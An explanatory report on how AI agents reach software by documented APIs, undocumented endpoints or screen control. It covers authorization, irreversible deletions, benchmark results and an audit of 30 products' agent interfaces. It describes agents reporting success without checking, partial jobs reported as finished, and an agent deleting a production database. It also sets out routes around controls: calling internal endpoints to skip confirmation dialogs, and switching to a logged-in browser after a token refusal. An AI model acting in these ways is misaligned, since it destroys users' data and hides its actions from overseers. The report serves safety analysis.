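# How APIs, documentation and exploration affect what AI agents can safely reach in software

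## How software agents reach other software

An AI agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions in software to carry out a task someone gave it, such as moving a meeting in a calendar or clearing old records out of a database. To do this, it has to use programs that other people wrote, usually without agents in mind. Many of these programs offer an application programming interface (API), the set of operations that other programs can call. An agent can read the API's documentation and call the operations it needs. It can also explore by using the screen as a person would, watching the network traffic, or trying calls to see which ones get a response. This exploration-based access needs no documentation meant for the agent.

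Agents often explore software because they have little choice. *A Decade in a Day* (2026), a study of desktop applications, points out that these programs have interfaces for human users and for developers, but that most have no general set of typed commands. An agent must then interpret the screen or piece together low-level operations by itself.

The route an agent takes to reach other software can affect which operations it can carry out and what might stop it from carrying out the wrong one. Researchers disagree about which route is safer.

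### Three ways to delete one customer

A hypothetical small firm uses an invoicing program in a web browser. One of the firm's customers is a bakery, customer number 4182, whose page has a button labelled "Delete customer".

The company that sells the program also publishes a documented API, meaning that it offers the API to outside programs and describes how to use it. According to the documentation, another program can delete the bakery's customer record by sending the company's server the request `DELETE /v1/customers/4182`. An address like `/v1/customers/4182`, where other programs can call one or more operations, is called an endpoint.

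Pressing the button also calls an endpoint, because the customer records are on the company's server. The code in the page sends the request to a different address, such as `/internal/remove-customer`. The company wrote that endpoint for its own pages and never published it for others, so it is part of an undocumented API (some writers call this an "internal" or "shadow" API). An agent that controls the browser can still find the endpoint, because ordinary browsers have a panel that lists the requests a page sends.

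Companies often also publish their documentation as a machine-readable specification, a file in a standard format that lists the endpoints with their inputs and outputs. OpenAPI is a common format for these files. The OpenAPI Initiative, which maintains the format, describes its purpose as letting people and computers understand a service without its source code or inspecting network traffic. The invoicing program's file would list the documented deletion endpoint but not the internal one, so an agent would still have to inspect traffic to find the internal one. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a newer standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, lets software describe its tools and data directly to AI models.

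### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

Before the server deletes anything, it should check who is calling and what the caller may do. The first check is authentication, which NIST, the US standards institute, defines as verifying the identity of a user, process or device. The second is authorization, which NIST describes as verifying that a requested action "is approved for a specific entity". A trainee at the firm can pass authentication but fail authorization, because trainees may not delete customer records.

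Programs usually identify themselves with a token, a secret string they send with each request. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the published standard for issuing tokens on a user's behalf, describes an access token as a string that denotes a particular scope and lifetime. The scope is the list of operations the token permits. A firm could give its agent a token that can read customer records but not delete them, and that expires on Friday. The server enforces these limits, so they apply regardless of what the model outputs.

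CS 161's *Cookies and Session Management*, a chapter in a computer security textbook, explains that after a user logs in through a browser, the server generates a session token and sends it to the browser as a cookie. The browser then returns the cookie with later requests. Such a session normally has all of the user's permissions, so if the firm's bookkeeper is allowed to delete customer records, anything that operates her logged-in browser can delete them too.

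This resembles an old problem with passwords. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft successor to the 2012 standard, describes the problems that arise when people give applications their passwords. The application gets overly broad access, and the owner cannot limit it to some of the data or to a certain period. The owner also cannot revoke one application's access without changing the password, which locks out all the others.

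### What the server receives

Suppose now that an agent deletes the bakery by each route.

An agent using the documented API sends `DELETE /v1/customers/4182` with its token to delete a customer record. The server looks up the token, finds that the company issued it to the agent, and deletes the record if the token's scope includes deletion. Otherwise, it refuses. If the company keeps a proper log, the entry records the token, the operation and the time, so anyone who reads it later can tell that the agent was responsible.

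On the screen route, the agent clicks the button and confirms the warning, and the code in the page calls the internal endpoint with the bookkeeper's cookie. The server finds a valid session for someone who may delete customers, so it deletes the bakery's record. Unless the company looks for signs of automation, nothing in the request distinguishes the agent from the bookkeeper. Peng (2026), in *Agent-Callable Feature Coverage*, writes that an agent clicking through a screen holds no scoped credential and "triggers no structured event". The second claim is a little too strong for a web program like this one, because the click causes a request that the server can log, although under the bookkeeper's name.

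The remaining route bypasses the page. The agent has seen the internal request once, so it writes the same request itself, with any customer number and the same cookie. The server can receive exactly what the button would have sent, but the confirmation dialog never opens because it exists only in the page's code. The agent also bypasses any other check that the company put in the page but did not repeat on the server. For example, if only the page blocks the action for customers with unpaid invoices, by greying out the button, an agent that calls the endpoint directly can still send the request for those customers.

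### Clicking compared with calling

A computer-use agent operates a program through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's current documentation for its Claude models, describes the process as a loop. A developer's application gives the model a list of available actions, such as taking a screenshot, clicking or typing. The model replies with an action and, for a click, usually a pair of pixel coordinates. The application performs the action and returns the result, often as a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model requests no more actions.

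To delete the bakery this way, the agent has to find the customer in a list, open the page, find the button, deal with the dialog and check that the bakery is gone. Each step depends on reading a picture of the screen correctly. The agent clicks on a point on the screen, so if a notification pushes the page down by a centimetre, the click may land on a different button. Anthropic also warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action has worked and carries on without checking.

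An agent using an API can do a whole job with one request and get the reply as structured text. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of creating a meeting in Google Calendar, which takes one API call, whereas an agent using the screen has to navigate the calendar, fill in the fields and click to save. The paper's comparison favours the API on speed and reliability but the screen on coverage, since an agent with an API can use only what the developers chose to expose. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* promotes the same advantage of using the screen, that an agent can work in applications that nobody built for automation.

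### The screen as an unplanned safeguard

Designers put warnings and confirmation dialogs on screens because people make slips. In the invoicing program, the delete button might be at the bottom of a menu that only administrators have, and the dialog might show that the bakery has three unpaid invoices. Deleting four hundred customers would take someone most of an afternoon, and a colleague might notice before the end. Nobody designed these obstacles for AI agents, but an agent using the screen has to get through them too.

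A program can call a documented endpoint for four hundred customer numbers in a short time if the server doesn't limit the rate. Some real APIs also allow permanent deletion in a single request. *Delete a customer*, in Stripe's API reference, describes a request that permanently deletes a customer and immediately cancels any active subscriptions. The deletion cannot be undone, although the customer's record can still be retrieved for its history. Google's *Method: users.messages.delete* describes a call that immediately and permanently deletes a Gmail message. Google recommends a separate operation that moves the message to the trash, but the caller has to choose it. According to Google's documentation, the delete call in Google Drive also bypasses the trash, and deleting a folder deletes everything inside it that the user owns.

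APIs don't have to be like this. *Delete a customer*, a documentation page from the subscription-billing company Chargebee, lists conditions that a customer must meet before deletion, including having no linked gift subscription. Chargebee then schedules the deletion, which becomes permanent after only a few minutes. Still, conditions that a server enforces can apply to every caller, including one that never reads the page.

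Screens also provide less protection than they appear to, because much of it relies on somebody reading the warning. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents on manipulative screens, found that agents overlooked abusive data-collection terms and left them selected. Teams of agents and human supervisors remained vulnerable, and some supervisors developed tunnel vision.

The slow pace is also ending. Claude can now return several actions in one turn, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, and the application runs them in order. A batch can finish a multi-step operation within a single turn, so Anthropic advises developers who want a person to confirm consequential actions to make that check before each action. In the invoicing program, one batch could in principle contain both the click on "Delete customer" and the click on "Confirm". The warning would then appear and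 disappear before the model or a person had read it.

### Reach, permission and the ability to undo

An agent's reach is the set of operations it can carry out with its access and abilities, whether or not anyone intended it to. Permission is narrower and has two layers, the firm's instructions and the access granted by the agent's token, which can easily differ. A firm may tell its agent only to correct customers' addresses, but the server checks only the token. The *Delete Customer* page for Polar, another billing service, lists `customers:write` as the scope for deleting a customer, with no separate permission for deletion. If correcting an address requires the same scope, as the name suggests, a firm that wants its agent to correct addresses must also give it the power to delete customers.

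An agent can also do more than its list of permitted operations seems to allow. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, note that individually permitted calls can combine to produce a result that is not permitted. For example, an agent that may edit the bakery's record but not delete it could blank out every field, and the firm would still lose the customer's details. An agent may also do less than its permissions allow if it never finds an operation that its token covers.

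Whether an action can be reversed doesn't depend on whether it was authorized. A server can check a token correctly and then permanently delete the bakery. An agent that exceeds its instructions does little lasting harm if it only moves the bakery to a trash folder. Peng separates accessibility (whether an agent can call an operation) from discoverability (whether it can find and understand it) and controllability (whether it can use it safely). He includes limits, warnings, confirmation and recovery in controllability, so a product can be accessible and discoverable but offer no way to recover from a mistake.

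### Two positions on documented interfaces

Some argue that documented interfaces make agents safer because the companies that own the interfaces can limit and log what agents do. Zhu and Cai call APIs the most legible way for an agent to act, because each call names the operation and its inputs, and the service can identify the caller, check the request and record it. Zhang and colleagues add that a company can secure each endpoint separately, whereas an agent that works through the screen may accidentally use a destructive control. Peng argues that withholding an API no longer keeps agents out, because they can use the screen instead, where the company has less control over them.

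The opposing position is that documented interfaces widen what agents reach, and that capable agents get there by exploring anyway. Some of the best support for it comes from the same paper by Peng. He warns that the screen is not a safe boundary once agents can discover and call an API beneath it, because what they reach then depends on what they can find and call, regardless of what the vendor intended. His agents held administrator credentials, and he presents the problem as a structural risk without measuring how often it causes harm.

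*LUMOS* (Thota, 2026) describes a prototype designed in response to similar worries. It steers an agent through visible controls, avoids hidden back-end calls, and requires explicit confirmation before the agent sends an email or deletes data. Zhang and colleagues, who praise APIs, acknowledge that a user can watch an agent click and step in, while API calls mostly run out of sight. Thota has planned a comparison with other approaches but hasn't yet run it, so his design shows what a cautious screen agent could look like, not whether it would do less damage.

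The two claims in this second position are in tension. If agents can reach everything by exploring, documentation cannot widen their reach by much. Both claims can hold only if documentation mainly helps weaker agents, or lets agents find the same operations faster and with less effort. The extent to which this is true has to be tested, and the answer may change as models improve.

The case for documented interfaces assumes that owners will issue narrow tokens and keep good logs, but they may not. Even a narrow token limits an agent only if the agent has no other way in. Zhu and Cai recommend that agents use structured calls where these are adequate and the screen where they are not, with the same rules and records for both, because otherwise agents could use the screen to bypass the controls. In the invoicing program, the server might refuse to delete the bakery because the agent's token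 is read-only. If the agent then deletes it through the browser where the bookkeeper is still logged in, the log will show one refused request from the agent, followed by an ordinary deletion by the bookkeeper.

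## Screen or programmatic interface: what matched tests show

Withholding an API keeps agents out only if they do much worse without one, as they did in a 2024 test. In *Beyond Browsing*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested three agents on WebArena, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that runs on working copies of a code-hosting site, a map, a shop and a discussion forum. All three agents used OpenAI's GPT-4o. One could only browse, one could only write code that called the sites' APIs, and a hybrid agent could switch between the two at any step. The browsing agent completed 14.8% of the tasks, the API agent 29.2% and the hybrid agent 38.9%.

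In one task, the agents had to count the commits (saved changes) a certain user had made to a project on GitLab, the code-hosting site. The browsing agent logged in, found the list of commits and scrolled until it had used up its 15 steps, then answered that the user had made none. The API agent fetched the list and counted the user's commits with three lines of code.

### What the 2024 agents could reach on each site

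The advantage varied a great deal with the site's API.

| Site | Endpoints | Browsing only | API only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 988 | 12.8% | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Map | 53 | 20.2% | 45.4% | 45.9% |
| Shop | 556 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 25.7% |
| Shop administration | 556 | 22.0% | 20.3% | 41.2% |
| Copy of Reddit | 31 | 10.4% | 18.9% | 51.9% |

The number of endpoints mattered less than whether they covered the tasks. The map had only 53 endpoints, but they were well documented and did most of what the tasks needed. The copy of Reddit began with 18 undocumented endpoints and none for voting on a post. Song and colleagues had GPT-4o write documentation from the site's code. When they added 13 endpoints modelled on the real Reddit's, the API agent's score rose from 9.4% to 18.9%.

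In a random sample of 100 tasks examined closely, half had no solution through the API alone. The API agent solved 33 of the other 50, so the model could use an API fairly well when the API had the right operations.

The 24-point gap probably overstates how much browsing held agents back. Other teams' browsing agents scored 35.5% and 36.5% on the same benchmark, although the better one used prompts inspired by WebArena's own tasks. The browsing agent in the experiment read each page as a text outline of its buttons and fields, so the result is weak evidence about agents that work from screenshots.

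One of the hybrid agent's successes also matters for safety, because the agent used the browser to do something the API didn't support. The task was to delete all the negative reviews of a product in the shop. The API agent failed because the shop's API had no operation for checking or deleting reviews. The hybrid agent used the API to look up the product's address, then opened the page in the browser and deleted the reviews there.

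### The same 440 tasks by both routes

By 2026 the best screen agents were ahead in at least one careful test. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs, including a sound editor, a spreadsheet and a web browser. Some agents worked from screenshots and could only click, drag, scroll, type and use keyboard shortcuts. The others typed text commands at a command line, with a ready-made set of commands for each program from a project called CLI-Anything. These commands resemble an API because each one names an operation and takes inputs.

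The researchers rewrote the tasks to describe only the result, with no hint about which buttons to press. Both groups of agents got the same goals and starting states. The same automatic checks then inspected what each agent left behind, and a task counted as passed only if every check succeeded. The command-line agents could read files but were told not to edit them directly, because that would have bypassed the commands under test.

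The best screen agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of the tasks. The best command-line agent, OpenAI's Codex with the newer GPT-5.5, passed 48.2%. The gap was much wider for models tested with both interfaces. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 55.9% by screen, but both it and GPT-5.4 passed only 24.3% by command line.

Scores like these also depend on the harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions. *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (2026) reports that the mean score on the same 55 desktop tasks fell from 81.64 to 28.90 when the harness changed. The screen agents and command-line agents in the 440-task test necessarily had different harnesses, so the eleven-point difference between the best of each is not strong evidence that one interface is better. Zhou and colleagues got a more informative result by keeping the agent the same and changing the commands.

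### Supplying the missing commands

The researchers had Codex compare each check with the code and documentation of the available commands. The commands could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the checks. Codex then repaired or added commands until tests of each program covered every check. With the repaired set, the same agent passed 69.3% of the 440 tasks, up from 48.2%.

| Kind of program | Screen | Original commands | Repaired commands |
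|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and references (Obsidian, Zotero) | 42.9% | 22.4% | 81.6% |
| Audio (Audacity, MuseScore) | 73.5% | 42.9% | 81.6% |
| Graphics debugging (RenderDoc) | 51.2% | 9.8% | 48.8% |
| Video calls (Zoom) | 70.0% | 50.0% | 95.0% |
| Game development (Godot) | 84.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Spreadsheets (LibreOffice Calc) | 61.1% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
| Web (Chrome) | 88.2% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
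| All 440 tasks, including other kinds | 59.1% | 48.2% | 69.3% |

The model, tasks and checks stayed the same, so the extra 21 points came from the commands. Gaps in the interface had held the agent back more than any general weakness at using commands. Consistent with this, the researchers attributed 93.8% of the 80 failed command-line runs they examined mainly to commands that were missing or did not work as documented. In one task, agents had to add a label track with four chapter titles to an audiobook in Audacity. Every screen agent did this through the menus, while the command-line agents all failed because the commands could not reliably create the labels.

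The opposite happened with a four-page diagram in draw.io. The command-line agents could create and name the pages directly, while the screen agents ran out of steps before finishing the diagram.

Zhou and colleagues stress that the 69.3% is an upper bound. They used the test's own checks to decide which commands were missing, and a company writing commands for its product has no such list of what agents will need. Even after the repair, nearly a third of the tasks still failed, and results on spreadsheets and text documents got somewhat worse.

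An interface's design affects what agents can do in practice, even when the interface covers every operation. *ASIL* (2026) describes a layer that gives agents a structured account of a program's state and a set of meaningful actions, in place of screenshots and clicks. On 60 LibreOffice tasks, agents using this layer scored 28 to 38 points higher than agents using UNO, LibreOffice's own programming interface, even though UNO exposes everything in LibreOffice that a program can automate. On 20 draw.io tasks, the layer had no such advantage over draw.io's existing interface for agents.

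### Instructions for the screen

Screen agents had different problems. Of 80 failed runs by GPT-5.4, the researchers attributed 61.3% mainly to execution mistakes, such as doing steps in the wrong order, missing a confirmation or stopping too early, and the other 38.7% to not finding the right control. Some agents also reported success without checking that the program had saved anything.

Zhou and colleagues added step-by-step instructions to 176 tasks, naming the menus, dialogs and buttons to use. GPT-5.4's average time fell from 397 to 315 seconds, but its pass rate barely changed, from 59.7% to 60.2%. This suggests that not knowing the program wasn't the main problem.

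Here, a guide to the screen mostly helped a capable agent reach the same results faster rather than reach new ones. This may not hold for APIs, because a screen already displays many of its operations, while an agent using an API without documentation has to guess or discover an endpoint's address.

### How the choice of tasks affects the winner

The choice of tasks can favour either route. *OpenComputer* (2026), the project from which Zhou and colleagues drew their tasks, includes an earlier comparison on 343 tasks in 14 programs. It excluded programs that made no sense to use from a command line. Screen agents using GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still passed 75.2% and 73.0% of the tasks, more than Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code passed by command line. Claude Code was much faster, averaging 141 seconds per task against 288 and 622 for the screen agents.

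*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), a study of agents on phones, found the reverse. On 45 tasks picked because they suited a command line, every command-line agent beat every screen agent. The gaps were widest on tasks such as finding the top few items in a long list or filtering by several conditions. No screen agent completed more than 11% of the tasks that ran across several apps, possibly because these agents saw only one screenshot at each step and lost track of what they had seen earlier.

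Neither result shows that one interface is better in general. Commands suit a task like totaling four hundred invoices, while the screen may work better for adjusting the layout of a single invoice.

### When both routes offer the same operations

A cleaner comparison would give the screen and the API exactly the same operations. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) came close to this in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* because they wrote the software themselves. They had entered a screen agent in four research competitions and built a program for each one, with buttons for the actions the task required. They then compared these programs with text APIs for the same operations, using the same task inputs and the same version of Google's Gemini Flash model within each pair.

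| Task | API | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a place in a 3D scene from a description | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| Finding a place by talking to a guide | 67.4 | 63.4 |
| Marking part of a 3D scan, such as a drawer handle | 26.7 | 28.1 |
| Marking described objects throughout a video | 95.8 | 94.6 |

The scores for the two interfaces differ by at most four points, and the screen scored higher in two of the four comparisons. Aggarwal and Welleck expect sufficiently capable agents to perform equally well through either interface, though perhaps not equally fast.

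These tasks are unusual for an agent that uses software, since none involves editing a customer record or finding a setting four menus deep. The programs were also new and built for the agent, with a limited set of controls, whereas commercial programs gain features over decades. The comparison supports the narrow claim that a current model need not do much worse working through pictures and clicks when the screen offers the same operations as the API. This fits the results from the repaired commands, where much of the apparent difference between the routes came from what each one offered.

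### Current scores on ordinary desktop tasks

OSWorld is the best-known test of agents on ordinary desktop software. When it appeared in 2024, people completed 72.4% of its tasks and the best agents less than 12.2%. XLANG Lab, which created OSWorld, later released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, with help from several companies whose models are tested on it. OSWorld-Verified has 369 tasks, and according to Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* (2026), its maintainers run the agents themselves under consistent settings.

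Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results up to 7 August 2026, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and Claude Opus 5 at 83.4%, both using only the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 62.9% in October 2025. The highest score was 90.2%, from a system that could also write and run code. Claude Fable 5 scored nearly 14 points above the human figure. That figure comes from the original version of the test, so the comparison is approximate, but the gap is too large to dismiss. On tasks of this length, the best agents can now do most of what a person can do at the screen, even without an API.

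Longer jobs remain harder for agents. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes OSWorld 2.0 as a separate benchmark of 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The best agent on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, as of August 2026, was Claude Opus 5, which completed 44.33% of the tasks in full. Its partial score, the average share of each task's checks that it satisfied, was 77.67%, so it often did most of a job and left the rest undone or wrong. In the invoicing program, an agent like this might move three hundred of four hundred customers to a new billing plan and then report that it had finished.

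### Doing screen tasks without the screen

The designers of OSWorld wrote its tasks for people and agents that look at a screen. *Towards Universal Digital Agents*, a blog post of May 2026, reports results for coding agents given the same tasks with no special means of controlling the screen. Codex with GPT-5.5 completed 54.0% of the tasks and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 completed 49.9%. The same two models scored 78.7% and 78.0% as screen agents. The post also gives higher, audited scores for the coding agents, 71.8% and 68.5%, but no audited scores for the screen agents to compare them with.

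Coding agents can do this because the tests judge only the final result. Many desktop programs keep their documents and settings in ordinary files, so an agent that can edit those files doesn't have to open the program. In an example from *CUA-Universe* (2026), an agent had to change how the code editor VS Code moves the cursor during debugging. An agent limited to the screen searched the settings pages until it had used up its 60 actions. An agent that could also run commands found the setting's name on the screen, wrote the new value into the settings file and checked that it had stayed there, using 12 screen actions and 5 commands.

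Editing a file directly also bypasses any checks and warnings in the program's own windows. The program may reject a bad value typed into a settings page but not detect the same value in the file until the next time it starts.

The finding applies less to software that runs on a remote server. The bakery's record isn't stored on the bookkeeper's computer, so an agent can reach it only through the invoicing company's server, which can reject the request. Desktop results may therefore overstate how easily agents can get around the interfaces of online services.

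### The security comparison as a hypothesis

Everything so far concerns whether agents can complete a task. In March 2025, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft compared API agents with screen agents on nine dimensions, including security and transparency. They reasoned from how the two kinds of interface work rather than from an experiment, so their conclusions are best read as hypotheses.

They argue that APIs are more secure because each endpoint can be protected separately and because an API agent is more predictable, since it can choose only from a predefined set of operations. They also expect rules on mouse movements and keystrokes to be harder to enforce, because screen interfaces were designed for people. The screen has the advantage only in transparency, because a user can watch the agent work.

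The paper also predicted that API agents would be faster, and in the later 440-task test the best command-line agent averaged 188 seconds per task, compared with 456 for the best screen agent. It predicted that API agents would be more reliable too when they have well-defined endpoints, and that condition turned out to be important. With the original commands, the best command-line agent's pass rate ranged from 9.8% in one kind of program to 100% in another, while the best screen agent's stayed between 42.9% and 88.2%.

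None of these numbers tests the security claims. The scores in the three main comparisons, by Song and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, and Aggarwal and Welleck, record whether the agent reached the goal. They do not record whether it attempted something outside its permissions, whether a person could have stopped it in time or whether anyone could have undone the result. Zhou and colleagues check the parts of a program's state that matter to the task. If an agent corrected the bakery's address but also deleted the customer on the next line, a check of the address alone would count the task as a success.

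In the 440-task test, the researchers used written instructions to restrict agents to one route, so the restriction depended on the agents' cooperation. That is reasonable in a test of ability, but a company that relied on it for security would have no protection against an agent that ignored or misread the instructions.

The predictability argument also holds only if the agent can act solely through the API. Zhang and colleagues themselves describe UFO, an agent for Windows that uses a program's API where one exists and the screen where it doesn't. The API's predefined list doesn't limit what such an agent can do, just as it didn't in the case of the deleted shop reviews.

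To test the security hypothesis, researchers could give one model the same task and permissions through each route, place other customers' records beside the bakery's, and count the records it changes without being asked to. They could repeat the test with a supervisor watching and count how many of those changes the supervisor notices before they become permanent.

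## An audit of 30 products and what agents could do with their APIs

Most of the command-line failures in the 440-task comparison came from missing or broken commands. To measure how common such gaps are in well-known products, Peng listed what people can do on screen in each of 30. He then checked whether an agent could do the same through an official interface, how well the vendor documented that interface, and what controls came with it.

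His standard is the "GUI–API parity principle", which holds that whatever people can do on screen, through the graphical user interface (GUI), agents should be able to do through a structured interface that includes suitable safety information. He compares this with making software accessible to disabled people, where developers added screen-reader labels to existing programs instead of writing separate programs for blind users.

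App developers have proposed the same principle. *Agent-native Architectures*, a guide by Dan Shipper of the media company Every and Anthropic's model Claude, calls parity the foundation of building apps for agents. In the guide, parity applies to outcomes rather than buttons, so an agent that can rewrite a note's file doesn't need a separate tool for tagging the note. The guide allows developers to restrict access for security or data integrity but makes open access the default. Peng's principle requires safety information in addition to access.

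### What counts as a capability

A capability in the audit is a result that a user would find valuable in itself. Exporting a video as an MP4 file counts, but clicking the export button doesn't. A language model drew up candidate lists from feature pages, help pages, product tours and changelogs, and a reviewer merged, split or removed entries. The final lists had 39 to 51 capabilities per product, 1,299 in all.

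For each one, Peng looked for an official and stable way for a program to do the same thing, such as an API, an MCP tool or a command-line tool. Clicking through the screen and calling undocumented endpoints didn't count. An operation in the invoicing program with only an internal endpoint would therefore count as having no API, even though an agent could call that endpoint. The audit measures what vendors offer to agents, which may be much less than what agents can reach.

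### Three scales from 0 to 3

Each capability gets a score for accessibility (A), discoverability (D) and controllability (C).

| Score | Accessibility | Discoverability | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Works only on the screen | No documentation, or only documents for people, such as a PDF | Basic login and no safety information |
| 1 | Incomplete API, such as one that can read but not write | Machine-readable specification with minimal descriptions | Tokens with scopes |
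| 2 | Complete API | Full descriptions, with examples and limits on inputs | Labels that mark operations as reading, writing or destructive |
| 3 | API that also states its conditions, tolerates repeated calls and lets the caller verify the result | Hints written for agents and a way to look up operations while running | Human confirmation, recovery procedures and a record of actions |

A capability with no API at all gets 0 on all three scales.

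The controllability scale combines two kinds of protection: scopes, which the server enforces, and risk labels, which work only if the agent, or the software around it, reads them and acts on them. A server that blocks deletion of the bakery's record protects it better than a label that marks deletion as destructive. The step from 1 to 2 may therefore improve safety less than the step from 0 to 1.

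### Computing the two measures

Peng combines the scores in two ways:

Callable Coverage = capabilities with A of at least 2 ÷ all capabilities

ACFC = the average, over all capabilities, of (A + D + C) ÷ 9

ACFC stands for Agent-Callable Feature Coverage. Dividing by 9, the highest possible total, keeps it between 0 and 1. Suppose the invoicing program had only four capabilities:

| Capability | A | D | C | Total |
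|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create an invoice | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Delete a customer | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Report on late payments | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Redesign the invoice layout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the four have an A of at least 2, so Callable Coverage is 50%. The totals add up to 16 out of a possible 36, so ACFC is 0.44.

Two very different changes could each raise the company's ACFC to 18 ÷ 36, or 0.50. The company could add a confirmation step, a trash folder and a log to customer deletion, which would raise that capability's C from 1 to 3. Or it could release a complete API for redesigning layouts, with only a PDF for documentation and a basic login for control, which would change that capability's scores from 0, 0, 0 to 2, 0, 0. A higher ACFC can mean that a product has become safer or merely that agents can do more with it, so the three scores are more informative than the average.

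### When the agent can't find the controls

Adding the scores also hides a problem with an operation that has an excellent API and full controls but no usable documentation. With A = 3, D = 0 and C = 3, its total is 6 out of 9. Peng suggests a staged alternative, in which D can't count for more than A, and C can't count for more than either of the others:

A + the smaller of A and D + the smallest of A, D and C

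For the same operation, this gives 3 + 0 + 0 = 3. The reasoning is that an agent has to find and understand an operation before it can use safety information about it.

That is right for risk labels but not for controls that the server enforces. If the invoicing server makes the bookkeeper confirm every deletion, the rule also applies to an agent that has never seen the documentation. The company would get no credit for this rule in the staged score.

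Peng kept the additive version because he expected the choice to make little difference, since his average scores already fall from 1.81 for A to 1.64 for D and 1.42 for C. Airtable, a database product, is an exception, with median scores of 1, 2 and 2. A capability with those scores gets 5 on the additive scale and 3 on the staged one.

### What vendors offer to agents

Of the 1,299 capabilities, 929 had a complete API, so overall Callable Coverage was 71.5%. The median ACFC across the 30 products was 0.55. 49 capabilities got the full 9 points, and 156 had no API.

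| Product | Main use | ACFC | Median A | Median D | Median C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Hosting code | 0.79 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Stripe | Payments | 0.77 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Slack | Messaging | 0.61 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Canva | Graphic design | 0.52 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Blender | 3D modelling | 0.40 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Notion | Notes and documents | 0.35 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CapCut | Video editing | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

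Developer tools did best as a group, with a median of 0.69, and creative tools did worst, with 0.41. Companies built many developer tools from the start to connect with other programs, whereas visual work is hard to break into separate API calls. CapCut, for example, accepts plug-ins but has no API equivalent of its main editing functions.

Most vendors let programs create, read, update and delete records through an API but offer analysis and configuration only in the user interface. Notion's API, for example, focuses on databases and omits permission management, among other things. Peng attributes this pattern to what earlier integrations needed rather than to deliberate policy. The omissions can protect users by accident, because an agent limited to an API without permission controls can't change who can see a document. A vendor that made everything in its interface available through its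 API would remove this protection and have to decide what should replace it.

The selection probably makes software look more open to agents than it is. Peng considered only mature products with public developer documentation, which excluded any program whose maker had never published any.

### Access without controls

At least a partial API existed for 1,143 capabilities. Their controllability scores were:

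| Controllability | Capabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0: basic login only | 83 | 7.3% |
| 1: tokens with scopes | 407 | 35.6% |
| 2: risk labels | 519 | 45.4% |
| 3: confirmation, recovery and records | 134 | 11.7% |

Of the capabilities, 42.9% had at most scoped authentication, and only 11.7% had full controls. Peng describes scoped tokens without risk labels as the most common gap, but he counted more capabilities that had risk labels and lacked full controls. Scopes also give little protection when they are too broad, as when an agent deleted the production database of the company PocketOS through a documented API.

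Blender's Python API covers nearly everything the program can do, but it has no scoped authentication or risk labels. Stripe offers a test mode, risk labels and idempotency keys, which let a program repeat a request without, for example, charging a customer twice. The two products have the same median documentation score, so Stripe's lead over Blender comes from its more complete API and its controls.

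The comparison is a little unfair to Blender because it is a desktop program. A payment company has to control requests that reach its servers from anywhere, while a Blender script usually runs on the user's computer with the user's permissions. There may be no server to issue or check a token. The missing controls are still a concern because such a script can often change other files on the computer.

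A good median also doesn't make every operation safe. Someone deciding whether to give an agent access to Stripe would still need to consider that its API can permanently delete customer records.

### How much depends on one coder

One expert assigned all of the roughly 3,900 scores. Peng published the evidence for each one, so others can dispute them, but without a second coder nobody knows how often two people would agree. The line between an incomplete and a complete API matters most for Callable Coverage. If another coder had judged half of the 214 incomplete APIs to be complete, Callable Coverage would have been about 80% instead of 71.5%.

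The scores also depend on how finely the coder divides a product into capabilities. Suppose the invoicing program's list had separate entries for creating, copying and emailing an invoice, each with scores of 3, 2 and 2. With six capabilities, the program's Callable Coverage would rise from 50% to 67% and its ACFC from 0.44 to 0.56, although the program itself hadn't changed. Peng tried to prevent this by defining capabilities as user goals and aiming for lists of similar length, but he hasn't tested how sensitive the results are to this choice.

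These problems make small differences between products hard to interpret, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between CapCut and GitHub or the small share of capabilities with full controls.

### Testing agents on ten products

Peng then tested whether an agent could use such APIs. He installed ten open-source products on his own computers, including the code-hosting program Gitea, the documentation wiki BookStack, and Snipe-IT, which companies use to track laptops and other equipment. Three of the ten came from the audit.

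The main agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It received a goal in ordinary language and a reference for the product's API, and it could act only by sending requests through a tool that logged them. A separate check of the product's data determined whether it had succeeded, so a false report of success did not count as a success.

With the full reference, the agent completed 56 of the 58 tasks for which a complete API existed. In one failure, it created a saved view in the document manager Paperless-NGX but left out some required settings. In the other, it had to change the configuration of the photo manager Immich, whose API accepts only the whole configuration at once. The server rejected four attempts as invalid.

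Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 55 of the 58 tasks, and Google's Gemma 4, a smaller model running on a local computer, completed 45. All three models failed the same two tasks. A complete API let even Gemma 4, the weakest of the three, complete more than three quarters of the tasks, but it still failed 11 that Opus 4.8 completed with the same reference.

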